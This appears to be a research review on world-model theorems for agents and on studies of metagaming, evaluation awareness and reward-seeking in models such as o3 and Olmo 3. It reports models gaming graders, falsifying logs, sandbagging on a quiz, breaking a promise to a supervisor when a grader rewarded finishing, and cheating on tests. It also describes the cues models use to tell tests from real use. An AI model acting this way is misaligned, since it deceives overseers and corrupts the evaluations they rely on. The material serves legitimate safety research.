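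None of these experiments tested whether a model can infer who oversees it from its own behaviour and then adjust its behaviour to suit them. Combining two of the experiments could test this. Suppose a model is given documents saying that Latent makes Pangolin, which replies in German, that another company makes Axolotl, and that Latent's graders mark down any answer of more than 50 words. After replying in German, the model receives a new question that mentions neither company nor any word limit. A second model gets the same test, but its documents say that the strict graders work for Axolotl's maker. Both sets of documents describe strict graders, so if only the first model kept its answers short, the most likely reason would be that it had inferred that the graders were its own.

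## Why acting for a goal can demand more than prediction

A model that writes, runs and submits code influences what it receives next, whereas a predictor can't influence the rater's marks it reads. The model's success may also depend on a scorer it never observes. Several recent theorems give conditions under which an agent can succeed only if its choices carry detailed information about its environment, including parts it can't see.

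### When outputs change what comes back

Suppose a log of graded answers shows that long answers usually score well, because careful writers tend to write more. A predictor can use length to predict these scores. But if the graders reward care, a model will gain nothing by padding its answers. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (2026) likewise distinguishes a predictor, which specifies what is likely to happen next, from a causal model, which specifies the mechanisms and therefore what an intervention would change. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) also requires a useful world model to capture which hidden variables matter for control.

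Acting can make this knowledge easier to acquire. A model that receives its scores could submit the same answer with and without padding and compare the scores. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) notes that people simplify causal learning in this way, but also that a system can behave adaptively without an explicit model of its surroundings. For example, model-free reinforcement learning strengthens actions that have led to reward without requiring the system to predict their consequences.

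What an agent needs to know depends partly on how its reward is calculated. In the standard framework that Zhu (2026) sets out in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, the agent receives an observation $o_t$ that may reveal only part of the world's state $s_t$, and it chooses an action $a_t$. The reward $r(s_t, a_t)$ can therefore depend on facts the agent doesn't observe. *Planning with Expected Free Energy in Learned World Models* (2026) instead makes the reward a known function of the observation alone.

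### The theorem

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) starts with an agent that sees the whole state. Its environment has finitely many states and at least two actions, and $P_{ss'}(a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. These probabilities never change, and the agent can reach any state from any other through some sequence of actions.

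The agent receives a goal and chooses its actions accordingly. A basic goal is to reach a certain state, or take a certain action in that state, now, at the next step or eventually. Basic goals can form a sequence, whose depth is the number of goals in it. A compound goal consists of several alternative sequences, and the agent achieves it by completing any one of them. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine in a series of steps or find an engineer and report the fault.

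The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at all such goals up to depth $n$. For each goal $\psi$, its policy $\pi$ must satisfy

$$P(\psi \mid \pi) \;\geq\; (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi'} P(\psi \mid \pi')$$

This is the regret bound. If $\delta = 0.1$, the agent succeeds at least 90 percent as often as the best possible agent. Richens and colleagues assume nothing about how the agent works inside or how anyone trained it. They prove that an investigator who only gives it goals and records its choices can calculate an estimate $\hat P_{ss'}(a)$ of every transition probability, with an error of at most

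$$\left|\hat P_{ss'}(a) - P_{ss'}(a)\right| \;\leq\; \sqrt{\frac{2P_{ss'}(a)\,(1-P_{ss'}(a))}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a transition with probability 0.3 and an agent with $\delta = 0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 at depth 101 and 0.007 at depth 10,001. Great depth can compensate for poor performance. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best one at depth 10,001 still reveals the probability to within about 0.02.

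### What the first action reveals

The proof uses goals that force the agent to place a bet. Suppose it must return to state $s$ and take action $a$ there ten times. It can achieve the compound goal in either of two ways:

- begin with action $a$, and then land in $s'$ on at most $k$ of the ten tries;
- begin with a different action $b$, and then land in $s'$ on more than $k$ of them.

The agent can't pursue both, because they begin with different actions. After the first action, skill hardly matters, because the agent can always return to $s$, it has no deadline, and chance determines where each try leads. If the transition probability is 0.3, the best possible success rates are as follows.

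| $k$ | Begin with $a$: at most $k$ | Begin with $b$: more than $k$ | Better first action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.85 | $b$ |
| 2 | 0.38 | 0.62 | $b$ |
| 3 | 0.65 | 0.35 | $a$ |
| 4 | 0.85 | 0.15 | $a$ |

As the investigator raises $k$, an optimal agent switches from $b$ to $a$ at $k = 3$, the median number of successes. Dividing 3 by the ten tries gives the estimate 0.3. If the probability were 0.7, the agent would switch at $k = 7$. With a thousand tries, the agent would switch near 300 or 700. The estimate would be more precise, but the goal would be much deeper.

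An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, but only within limits. With $\delta = 0.4$, it could choose $a$ as early as $k = 2$, because 0.38 is just over 60 percent of 0.62. It could not choose $a$ at $k = 1$, where the gap is too wide.

One-step goals don't have this effect. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect agent for such goals need not reveal anything about any particular transition probability. If all actions had the same effects, for instance, every choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were. A model that writes one short answer for one score is closer to this case than a coding agent that must complete hundreds of steps in order.

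Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's assumption. Even so, the recovered model's average error fell from 0.17 for the least trained agents and shallowest goals to 0.03 for the most trained agents and deepest goals. These agents had an explicit model of the environment and planned with it, so the experiment tests whether the procedure can recover a model from choices, not whether model-free training would produce one.

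In *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026) trained agents that learned only how much future reward to expect from each action, then calculated which environment would make those expectations consistent. In Reacher, a simulated arm, training on four goals was enough to recover accurate dynamics. The training rewards concerned only the arm's position, yet a new policy trained entirely inside the recovered model could also reach target velocities almost optimally. So model-free training can leave a network with more information about its environment than its rewards directly require.

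### Agents that randomise and cannot see

Richens and colleagues assume an agent that never randomises and always sees the true state. In February 2026, Cifuentes removed both assumptions in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*.

An agent that chose its first action by tossing a coin would win half of the bets above without knowing anything about the transition. The best agent can at most win them all, so the coin-tosser always does at least half as well. Cifuentes therefore requires $\delta$ to be below one half. Then the investigator can see which first action the agent favours, and the error again shrinks roughly in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$ as the number of tries grows. Cifuentes also has a result for agents that don't randomise, which needs only goals with two alternative sequences, whereas the original bets combine enormous numbers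 of them.

The extension to hidden states is more surprising because it holds even if every state looks the same to the agent. An agent that moves at random will eventually have taken action $a$ in $s$ ten times, without knowing when this happened. The success rates in the table are therefore still achievable. Only the first action requires any judgement, and the right choice still depends on the transition probability.

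Cifuentes notes that this depends heavily on how the goals are defined. They refer to the true states of the environment, so an agent can achieve one without realising it. If the goals referred only to observations, an optimal agent might not need to know the underlying world. The theorem also doesn't penalise taking a long time. If it did, wandering at random would no longer be the best policy, and Cifuentes thinks the result might then be false.

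### Two hidden states and one message

A small example shows why it matters whether a goal refers to hidden states or to observations. A model submits reports to an office, and each submission leaves the file in one of two states, "accepted" or "rejected". The office accepts a report with probability $p$ if it includes sources and 0.5 if it doesn't, regardless of what happened before. After every submission the model sees the same message, "received", so it never learns the outcome.

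Suppose the model now has a goal about the hidden states, which it can achieve in two ways. It can begin with a sourced report and then have at most five of its next ten sourced reports accepted, or begin with an unsourced report and then have more than five of its next ten sourced reports accepted. If $p = 0.3$, the first option succeeds with probability 0.95 and the second with probability 0.05. If $p = 0.7$, the probabilities are 0.15 and 0.85. A competent agent must therefore begin with a sourced report in the office where $p = 0.3$ and an unsourced report in the office where $p = 0.7$, although the two offices look identical to it. An investigator could estimate $p$ by replacing "five" with other numbers and observing which option the agent chooses.

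Suppose the goal instead counts how often the model sees the word "received". All ten messages say "received" in either office, so the model always succeeds by submitting an unsourced report first and then ten sourced ones. A perfect agent can therefore behave the same way whatever the value of $p$, and no investigator could work out $p$ from its choices.

The theorem doesn't explain how an agent could become competent at the first goal, since nothing it sees during an episode carries information about $p$. Training could supply this information. If a scorer knows which reports the office accepted and rewards achieving the goal, the updates will favour the right first choice. Information about $p$ would then reach the weights without appearing in an input. In pretraining, by contrast, a hidden cause matters only if it affects the text.

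Most real observations fall between these extremes. Suppose the office does report "accepted" or "rejected", but one message in ten is wrong. If $p = 0.3$, the model sees "accepted" with probability

$$0.9 \times 0.3 + 0.1 \times 0.7 = 0.34$$

To do well at a range of goals about messages, the agent now needs information about this figure. But an office with perfectly accurate messages and $p = 0.34$ would produce the same messages equally often, so the agent can do well at goals about observations without distinguishing the two offices.

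*What Capable Agents Must Know* (Nayebi, 2026) studies agents that bet on their future observations. For example, two histories may end with the same message, but one makes a fault mark 80 percent likely and the other only 20 percent. An agent that remembers the difference can win 80 percent of its bets, while an agent whose memory treats the two histories alike wins only 50 percent on average, however it bets. Nayebi proves that good average performance on such bets therefore requires an agent's memory to distinguish the histories, much as accurate prediction favours a belief state.

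A simple bet doesn't require exact probabilities, though. An agent betting on whether a fault mark will appear makes the same choice whether it puts the chance at 60 percent or 90 percent. Nayebi shows that an investigator can recover the probabilities by offering the same bet at different odds. In general, an agent is forced to make only the distinctions that its tasks test.

### From scores to scorers

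In the coding task with hidden tests, the reward depends on tests the model can't see, so the reward resembles a goal about hidden states. If a program instead rewards every answer under 50 words and the model knows the rule, the model can check its own output without knowing anything else about how the program works. A reward model that reads only the prompt and the answer is closer to the word-limit case, because it scores visible text. But which answers it scores highly is unknown at first, and training has to fit the model's behaviour to those scores.

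Even with hidden tests, ordinary training requires less than the theorem does. It usually rewards only a high score and never requires the model to bet on whether more than 30 percent of submissions will pass. To get as many reports accepted as possible, the model in the office would include sources if $p$ is above 0.5 and leave them out if it is below, so it would not need to know $p$ any more precisely than that.

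Where the theorem does apply, it guarantees knowledge of how outcomes depend on actions. $p$ would be the same whether a clerk, a computer program or a lottery decided which reports to accept, so an agent could succeed at every goal about acceptance without any information about which one it was.

Richens and colleagues use "contain" to mean that the agent's policy encodes a model of the environment, which they prove. They make no claim about whether the agent plans with this model or what the agent knows. *Math for AI safety* (2026) makes a similar point about an earlier theorem and asks whose variables the recovered model uses. In the office example, the investigator chose to ask about acceptance, and the agent may have no such concept. Similarly, a network can predict a rater's marks using two rules that don't mention a rater.

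This is still tracking, the lowest of the four levels. It is more impressive than a habit of handling empty lists, though, because the agent in the theorem has to use the same information correctly for many goals, while a habit may serve only one purpose.

An agent's goals may involve people. An office assistant might need to get a manager's signature before a contractor leaves, or persuade a reviewer to reopen a file. To be good at enough goals of this kind, an agent would need information about how managers and reviewers react. But they would be people in its environment, and it wouldn't have to identify any of them as its trainers.

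The theorem does not cover the claim "it changes me." Its states are states of the environment, and the policy stays fixed while the investigator questions it. No goal refers to the agent's weights or to how an update will change them. An agent could therefore meet every condition without encoding that its scores affect its future behaviour.

### What the assumptions leave out

The theorem assumes competence, so it doesn't show whether a particular course of training will produce it. A network with too little data or capacity may fail at deep goals, and then the theorem guarantees nothing about what the network has learned.

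Narrow tasks demand much less information than broad competence. Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026) consider the goals of Richens and colleagues unnatural. In *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, they study an agent that is optimal for just one reward function. They prove that its policy conveys exactly $n \log_2 m$ bits about an environment with $n$ states and $m$ actions, if all environments are equally likely beforehand. With 20 states and five actions, that is about 46 bits. A complete description of such an environment requires 1,900 separate probabilities, so an agent can be optimal for one reward function and still know almost nothing about its environment.

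Letcher and colleagues illustrate the problem with a maze. An agent that has learned only how far each square is from the exit can't distinguish two squares at the same distance, so it may be impossible to determine from its values which one a step leads to. Training on more goals removes this ambiguity. In environments that involve chance, their guarantee requires at least as many goals as there are states, although in their experiments a few goals were sometimes enough.

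Even a generally competent agent may lack information about rare events, which matters for oversight because inspections can be rare. Suppose one submission in a thousand triggers an audit. The error bound for an optimal agent at depth 101 is about 0.0045, more than four times the probability of an audit. An agent that behaved as if audits never happened would do just as well on bets of the kind used in the proof. Reducing the bound to half the audit's probability would require a depth of about 8,000.

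The theorem also assumes that the agent can return to any earlier state and try again, and its proof relies on these repeated attempts. Much real work doesn't allow them because some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone.

Finally, the transition probabilities never change, whereas developers often revise their tests and reward models. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), Richens and Everitt proved that an agent able to adapt to a large enough range of changes must have learned a causal model. Richens and colleagues explain that this can require more knowledge than achieving many goals in a fixed environment. Suppose a reviewer's approval and a green check mark always appear together. In a fixed environment, an agent needs to know only which submissions produce both. If developers then disconnect the check mark from the reviewer, an agent that still has to win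 approval needs to know which of the two depended on the other.

Changing the grader often could therefore push a model towards representing what produces its scores, but only if the same weights have to do well under both the old grader and the new one.

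## How reinforcement learning changes reasoning about graders

Reinforcement learning trains a reasoning model on many kinds of task, each scored in its own way, so the same weights have to satisfy many graders. The model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, before it answers. Researchers have searched these chains of thought for mentions of graders and tests at successive points in the training of OpenAI's o3 and the open model Olmo 3.

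### Metagaming in o3

In tabletop games, metagaming means choosing a move using knowledge from outside the game. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, published on OpenAI's alignment research blog, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) use the word for a language model's reasoning about feedback or oversight that lies outside the scenario in the prompt. For example, if a prompt asks a model to sort records by date and doesn't mention hidden tests, the model is metagaming when it considers whether such tests include an empty list. The same reasoning would not count as metagaming if the prompt had fully described the tests.

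Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness. A model that obeys an instruction because a monitor might catch a violation is metagaming even if it never considers whether the situation is a test. A metagaming model can also be wrong about what its overseers want. For example, a model given dangerous instructions to test whether it will refuse might recognise that it is being tested but conclude that obeying earns the reward.

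Schoen and Nitishinskaya studied a part of o3's reinforcement learning that aimed only at capabilities and came before any safety training. They tested the model on alignment evaluations, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend when it has some incentive not to. Over this period, the share of samples in which the model said it might be in such a test rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although it had not trained on tasks of this kind. The share stayed at zero on capability evaluations, which consisted of hard engineering tasks, so the model had not just started to call everything an alignment test. Metagaming in the broader sense rose on both kinds of evaluation, and OpenAI has seen it rise in newer training runs too.

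In a test that tempts the model to falsify a log, metagaming increased steadily while the length of the reasoning hardly changed. This suggests that the model wasn't mentioning graders more often just because it was writing more.

Another control reversed the incentive. When the researchers told the model that a quiz score above a certain threshold would block its deployment, it reasoned increasingly about the evaluation as training went on. When they told it that a score *below* the threshold would block deployment, they found no such increase under any of several definitions of evaluation awareness. They told the model outright in both versions that it was in an evaluation, so recognising the test can't explain the difference. The reasoning grew only when a good score would have an unwelcome consequence, which suggests that the model considered the evaluation's purpose mainly when it faced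 a conflict.

### Watchers, scoreboards and Redwood

The model's vocabulary for oversight also changed. Early in this training it rarely used words such as "watchers", "scoreboard" and "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and more often to refer to something outside the scenario. Schoen and Nitishinskaya found these words only after extensive reading by hand. A search for "grader" or "test" would have missed them, and relying on a fixed list of words could make metagaming seem to level off when only the vocabulary had changed.

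The names a model gives its testers can also mislead. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, noticed that GPT-5 sometimes correctly inferred that it was being tested but named the wrong organisation as the tester, such as Redwood Research, an AI safety group. In the five alignment tests that Schoen and Nitishinskaya examined most closely, the model they studied wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". It seemed to use the name for almost anything connected with AI safety or evaluation, so it may not have been mistaken about who was testing it. Either way, the name is poor evidence that the model had identified a particular overseer, though it does suggest that the model recognised the kind of situation it was in.

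### Why the model's beliefs were unclear

Schoen and Nitishinskaya often couldn't tell whether the model thought it was in training or in a test. In one chain of thought, it called the same setting both "the evaluation" and "the training environment". In others, it alternated between incompatible statements. As training went on, it also considered a wider range of guesses about what a task rewarded. In the test the researchers use to illustrate this, the rate of misaligned actions fluctuated but ended about where it had started, so the extra reasoning had no clear effect on the model's overall behavior.

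The question "does it think this is a test?" may be part of the difficulty, because it assumes that the model sorts situations into training, tests and ordinary use, and then acts accordingly. A model that reasons about what will count as success may not need these categories, since something could be checking its output in all three. In an experiment that supports this view, Schoen and Nitishinskaya steered the model along directions meant to separate tests from deployment. The steering improved its behaviour on some evaluations and worsened it on others, and in some cases steering in either direction removed the misaligned actions.

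*A Toy Environment For Exploring Reasoning About Reward*, a follow-up, avoids the question of whether a scenario is real. The prompt asks for one kind of number, but a stray note hints that a different kind earns a reward. Late in training, the model followed the hint more often than it had earlier, and more often than the released o3 did. Over training, it also became more likely to follow notes that mentioned a "score" or a "grade", but not notes that mentioned a "cost" or a "loss", so it was responding to what the note meant and not just to a conspicuous hint. Its reasoning was still hard to interpret because it went through nearly every plausible reading of the prompt, often several times.

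Researchers who discussed these results disagreed about whether the model valued reward for its own sake or as a means to something else, and the present evidence fits both views. One argument for the first view is that a model with a hidden long-term aim would be foolish to reveal its interest in reward on such a trivial task. The reply is that the model might reasonably expect no serious consequences, since developers seldom retrain a model heavily because of behaviour like this.

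### After safety training and in ordinary use

Safety training reduced metagaming in o3 on two tasks and increased it on a third. Between the late capabilities checkpoint and the released model, the rate on an impossible coding task fell only slightly, from 62.1 to 58.3 percent. On the quiz, metagaming rose from 23.5 to 54.5 percent and misaligned actions rose from 1.7 to 10.8 percent. In the log test, metagaming fell from 54.9 to 2.7 percent and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent.

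The drop in the log test may mean that the model learned to report honestly for the intended reasons, or that it learned to leave its thoughts about oversight out of the chain of thought. Schoen and Nitishinskaya were still looking for a way to tell which.

Stated metagaming is much rarer in ordinary use. Hand checks of flagged examples confirmed it in about 0.01 percent of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal use of Codex, its coding agent, and in about 0.03 percent of the assistant's turns in a sample from ChatGPT. These figures come from different models and count different things, so they can't be compared directly. In the confirmed cases, the model never showed any awareness that it was in deployment.

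### Olmo 3, stage by stage

OpenAI hasn't released o3's training data or intermediate checkpoints, so outside researchers can't trace where this reasoning comes from. They can investigate much more with Olmo 3, whose training data and intermediate checkpoints are public. In June 2026, two researchers measured how often the version with 32 billion weights mentioned a possible test at different stages of training. They sampled eight responses to each of 444 prompts, drawn from five collections of harmful requests and attempts to get round a model's safeguards. Another language model judged whether each chain of thought explicitly considered that the prompt might be a test.

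This measure overlaps with metagaming but isn't the same. It counts thoughts such as "maybe they're testing the AI's boundaries", which may be about a mischievous user rather than a grader.

At the end of the main pretraining stage, only about 1.2 percent of the chains of thought mentioned a test. Pretraining had mostly made the model better at producing a chain of thought in the required format, which it did in 68 percent of responses by the end. The rate of mentions was then high throughout supervised fine-tuning, though it declined slightly. It fell sharply after direct preference optimisation (DPO) and rose again during reinforcement learning, by about half on average. On Fortress, the collection with the most realistic prompts, it rose by a factor of 2 to 2.5.

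The base model already mentioned tests about 15 percent of the time before fine-tuning, up from 1.2 percent at the end of the main pretraining stage. A reader of the study tested the checkpoints in between and traced most of the increase to additional training on long documents. Nobody has yet identified which documents were responsible, but some of the model's tendency to mention tests evidently arose before it learned to be an assistant.

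For supervised fine-tuning, the training responses offer a simple explanation. Olmo 3 learned to imitate responses written by another model, DeepSeek-R1. On 6,735 safety-related prompts, 21 percent of those responses mentioned a possible test. In the preference data for the same prompts, 8 percent of the preferred responses and 1.6 percent of the rejected ones did.

The researchers suggested that mentions fell after DPO because 8 percent is less than 21 percent, so the model was trained on many preferred responses without them. Critics objected that DPO increases the probability of preferred responses relative to rejected ones, rather than simply imitating the preferred ones, and that mentions were more common in the preferred responses.

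A simplified calculation makes the objection precise. Suppose that DPO can change only the probability $p$ of mentioning a test, which starts at $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$. Let $a$ be the share of preferred responses that mention one and $b$ the share of rejected responses that do, and treat the two responses in a pair as independent. Pairs in which both or neither mention a test then have no effect. The loss is lowest when

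$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \log\frac{p_{\mathrm{ref}}}{1-p_{\mathrm{ref}}} + \frac{1}{\beta}\left[\log\frac{a}{1-a} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}\right]$$

where $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty for drifting from the reference model. The bracket is positive whenever $a$ is greater than $b$, however small both are. With $a = 0.08$ and $b = 0.016$, about 7.9 percent of pairs favour mentioning a test and 1.5 percent favour not mentioning one. DPO should therefore have increased the rate.

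The calculation refutes the proposed explanation only within this simplified model, and the cause of the fall in mentions of tests is still unknown. Real DPO changes the probability of whole responses, so these mentions could have become rarer along with another feature of the rejected responses, such as a hesitant style. The effect could also vary between prompts, which the overall percentages would not show.

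The researchers also examined whether the model behaved differently when its response mentioned a test. Prompts that look like tests are often ones a model would refuse anyway, so they compared responses that mentioned a test with responses to the same Fortress question that didn't. During reinforcement learning, the link between mentioning a test and refusing seemed to grow stronger, but it varied greatly from one checkpoint to the next.

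### Changing beliefs about what the grader rewards

To test whether a model's beliefs about its grader cause its behaviour, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed those beliefs and observed how the model behaved. Counting how often a model mentions a grader can't establish this causal link. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. By this definition, a model that earns high scores purely from habit isn't reward-seeking.

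The main experiments involve harmless choices of coding style, such as whether to build a Python list with a loop or a comprehension, a more compact expression. The method has four steps.

1. A language model writes about 9,200 documents, including news articles, memos and papers. Half describe an OpenAI grader that gives higher scores to comprehensions, and half describe users who prefer loops.
2. The researchers fine-tune one copy of the model under study on these documents. They fine-tune a second copy on documents with the two preferences reversed.
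3. Both copies receive the same programming tasks, which mention neither preference.
4. The researchers compare how often each copy uses comprehensions.

If $R_1$ is the rate of comprehensions when the grader prefers them and $R_2$ is the rate when the users do, the measure is

$$\Delta = \log\frac{R_1}{1-R_1} - \log\frac{R_2}{1-R_2}$$

A positive value means the model sides with the grader. Other versions replace the users with OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law.

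The opposing preference is needed because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users want the same thing and write comprehensions to please them. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), a shorter account of the work, adds that the documents might also make the model more likely to think of comprehensions. Because the documents describe two opposed preferences, both copies read about both styles. The documents never describe how AI models respond to the grader, so the copies have no such behaviour to imitate.

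Højmark and colleagues avoided stating the preferences in the prompt because a model might disbelieve them or treat the conflict as a test. This happened in some of their transcripts, including one where the model concluded that a stated grader preference was a trap and chose the other side.

They applied the method to four checkpoints from o3's capabilities training. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the model sided with the grader more strongly as training progressed, whether the grader's preference conflicted with the wishes of users or OpenAI's leadership, or with the law. Its choices between the other parties changed comparatively little. The increase was clear on short Python tasks, but results on longer programming exercises were mixed.

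They also tested a more serious choice. In this experiment, the model could finish a coding task only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. One set of documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and the other set reversed these preferences. The model broke its promise at the following rates:

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
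|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The belief that the grader rewarded finishing the task roughly doubled the early checkpoint's odds of breaking its promise and multiplied the late checkpoint's odds by about 68. Before reading any of the documents, the late checkpoint broke its promise about as often as it did in the 87 percent condition. It may therefore have already expected the grader to reward finished tasks, so that only documents to the contrary changed its behaviour much. A second test, which tempted the model to falsify a report, also produced a small difference at the early checkpoint and a large one at the late checkpoint.

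In these experiments, information absent from the prompt affected what the model did, which is the fourth level, use. Some transcripts also contain self-location. In an example the researchers selected, the model reasons that it is ChatGPT, that the conversation may be part of its training, and that its code should therefore suit the grader. But the experiment doesn't test how much the model's behaviour depends on self-location, because all the documents about graders concerned OpenAI's. A further comparison could use documents about another company's grader. If the model followed those equally closely, it might have learned to favour whatever any grader rewards, without first working out which one applied to it.

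### How far to trust the measurement

Højmark and colleagues tested their method on three versions of the open model gpt-oss-120b, which they had trained to please the grader, the users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader on average. The original model had also favoured the grader, and the researchers think their training did not fully reverse this.

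Two models that Redwood Research had trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, where they learned to cheat on the tests, provided a more independent check. For the model based on gpt-oss-120b, the average difference in the grader's favour was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on Kimi K2.5, it was 15 points, compared with 2. Redwood had separately judged that the Kimi model had taken up this kind of behaviour less strongly than the gpt-oss model.

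The increase in o3 might only reflect later checkpoints remembering the documents better. When asked directly, all four checkpoints recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly. While working on tasks, however, the late checkpoint brought up the documents more often, and it almost always mentioned the grader and not the other party. The increase remained when the researchers kept only responses that recalled a preference correctly. This is some evidence against the memory explanation, though weak, because on ten of the 14 sets of tasks the filter left at most 1.1 percent of the early checkpoint's responses.

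A larger problem is that another method gave a different result. When the researchers stated the opposing preferences in the prompt, the early and late checkpoints both favoured the grader, but the late one did so no more consistently. Højmark and colleagues blame metagaming, which made the late checkpoint's choices harder to interpret, and note that it was also worse at following instructions in general. These explanations are plausible, but the prompt-based method had also passed a check in which the researchers told models whom to please, so success on planted preferences doesn't show which method to trust. The researchers prefer the document-based method partly because it showed the increase they expected.

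The study also has limits that more samples wouldn't remove. It follows a single training run and relies mostly on short tasks. Fine-tuning on the documents could change more than the intended beliefs. Højmark and colleagues also had to adjust the documents and training settings many times before the method worked reliably. If the method found no reward-seeking in a new model, they couldn't be sure whether the model wasn't seeking reward or the method had failed to detect it.

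### Selection, imitation or elicitation

Models reason more about graders as training proceeds, and there are three main explanations. Reinforcement learning may select for this reasoning because it leads to more reward. Models may imitate similar reasoning in text that people or other models wrote. Or training may elicit knowledge that models already had but seldom used.

Reasoning about the grader would need only a small advantage for reinforcement learning to make it more common. Suppose a model reasons this way in 2 percent of its attempts, and those attempts succeed 55 percent of the time while the rest succeed 50 percent of the time. If each round of training reproduces the successful attempts in proportion to their numbers, the odds of this reasoning grow by a factor of 1.1 per round. After 27 rounds, it would appear in about 21 percent of attempts.

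Several findings fit this explanation. Metagaming rose in o3 during a training stage that rewarded only capabilities. A version of o4-mini trained not to scheme never deliberately underperformed on the quiz in 600 samples, but after further capabilities training it did so in 14 of 600, and in many of those 14 it reasoned about how it was being graded. Anthropic also found that training an early snapshot of Claude Opus 4.8 on a wide range of real reward hacks made it considerably more aware of graders. Højmark and colleagues cite another Anthropic result, in which suppressing Claude Fable 5's internal representation of a grader lowered its reward in training.

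Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which studies deceptive behaviour in AI systems, argues in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* that test awareness emerges from training in general, not from a few badly designed tasks. He notes that stated awareness rose during the training of Claude Opus 4.5 to about the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the two had different training procedures. He acknowledges that the causes are not fully established. Two models from the same company may share much of their training text, which could also explain the similarity.

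Imitation best explains the high rate during Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning, because the training responses contain this reasoning. It is less convincing for the later rise in either model, since reinforcement learning supplies no responses to copy. Imitation could explain why o3 mentioned alignment tests 2 percent of the time at the start, but not why the figure then increased tenfold. It also doesn't easily explain why words like "scoreboard" referred to overseers more often as training continued.

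The case for elicitation rests on what models could do before reinforcement learning. Schoen and Nitishinskaya report that as o3 mentioned alignment tests more often, it did not get significantly better at telling real transcripts from tests when asked afterwards. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that probes could already separate test prompts from real conversations in the Olmo 3 base models, though they did so much better after supervised fine-tuning.

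*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that, averaged across models, reinforcement learning for reasoning made models exploit flaws in their tasks more often on all but one of its evaluations. It could not determine whether the models had started to think about new considerations or only to write down thoughts they already had. For o3, the experiments with documents suggest that training changed more than what the model wrote, because its beliefs about the grader came to affect its actions more.

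Elicitation and selection are compatible, and together they fit the later stages best. A model learns the concept of a grader in pretraining, and a few of its attempts use it. If those attempts score higher, reinforcement learning makes them more common. Selection alone wouldn't explain where the first attempts came from, but it is needed to explain why this particular knowledge surfaces out of everything the model learned.

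The least certain step is that reasoning about the grader earns more reward in these training runs. It might instead accompany something else that does, such as checking one's work more carefully. Researchers could test this by sampling many attempts at the same training task and comparing the scores of those that mention a grader with the scores of those that don't. They could then remove the mentions, let the model continue from that point, and see whether the scores fell. Both tests require attempts from the reinforcement learning stage, which Olmo 3's developers have not released.

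## Telling a test from ordinary use: what models represent and what they say

Counting how often a model writes about graders misses anything the model represents but doesn't write down. Researchers can also check whether a model distinguishes tests from ordinary use by asking it, probing its activations while it reads a prompt, or steering those activations and seeing what changes. An answer to a direct question shows what the model can work out once the subject has been raised. A probe can show that the activations contain information that separates tests from ordinary use, but not that the model uses it. Steering can show that changing the activations changes the output, but the intervention may affect more than a belief about tests.

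A model could recognise a customer's request as ordinary use and still expect the company to log it, so even a perfect measure of whether it distinguishes tests from ordinary use would capture only part of any belief that it is being observed.

### Asking the model

Joe Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), asked leading models to judge whether transcripts came from tests or from real use. Devbunova's *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (2026) reports that the models reached an AUROC of about 0.83, compared with about 0.92 for humans. An AUROC of 0.83 means that, given one random transcript from a test and one from real use, a model would rate the test transcript as more test-like about 83% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

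*Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, an interim report from the same project, describes how an early version worked. Three researchers collected 198 examples, ranging from exam questions and their own chats with Claude to full records of agents repairing software, and rated how realistic each one looked. They showed each example to a model and asked, for instance, whether the exchange was meant to help a real user or to test an AI. The answers depended heavily on the wording, so they averaged the results over 162 versions of the question. For GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the correlation with the human ratings was about 0.6 for chats and 0.8 for agent records.

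Many cues that influenced the models were superficial. In chats, multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of a test, while typos suggested a real person. In agent records, placeholder file names such as "foo/bar.py" made the setting look artificial, and a user who changed the requirements halfway through made it look real. Formal system instructions also seemed to indicate real use, but apparently only because the researchers had generated their "real" records with a single tool that used such instructions.

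The wording of the question also affects how models classify real traffic. A commenter on the report tried two of the questions on Claude Sonnet 4, using prompts from Anthropic's internal coding work. With one question, the model called 94 of 100 prompts real on all three attempts. With the other, it mistook many more of them for tests. Both times the model was judging a transcript, which an outsider could also do, so a high score is evidence of general knowledge about tests rather than of self-location.

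### Probing six open models

*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, an August 2026 study by Farzaneh Heidari, Amin Memarian and Guillaume Rabusseau, measures the distinction without asking about it. The researchers used 16 pairs of prompts from earlier work. Both prompts in a pair set the same task, but one presents it as coming from a real user and the other as coming from an AI evaluator. At each layer of a model, the researchers recorded the activations $a$ at the last token and averaged the differences:

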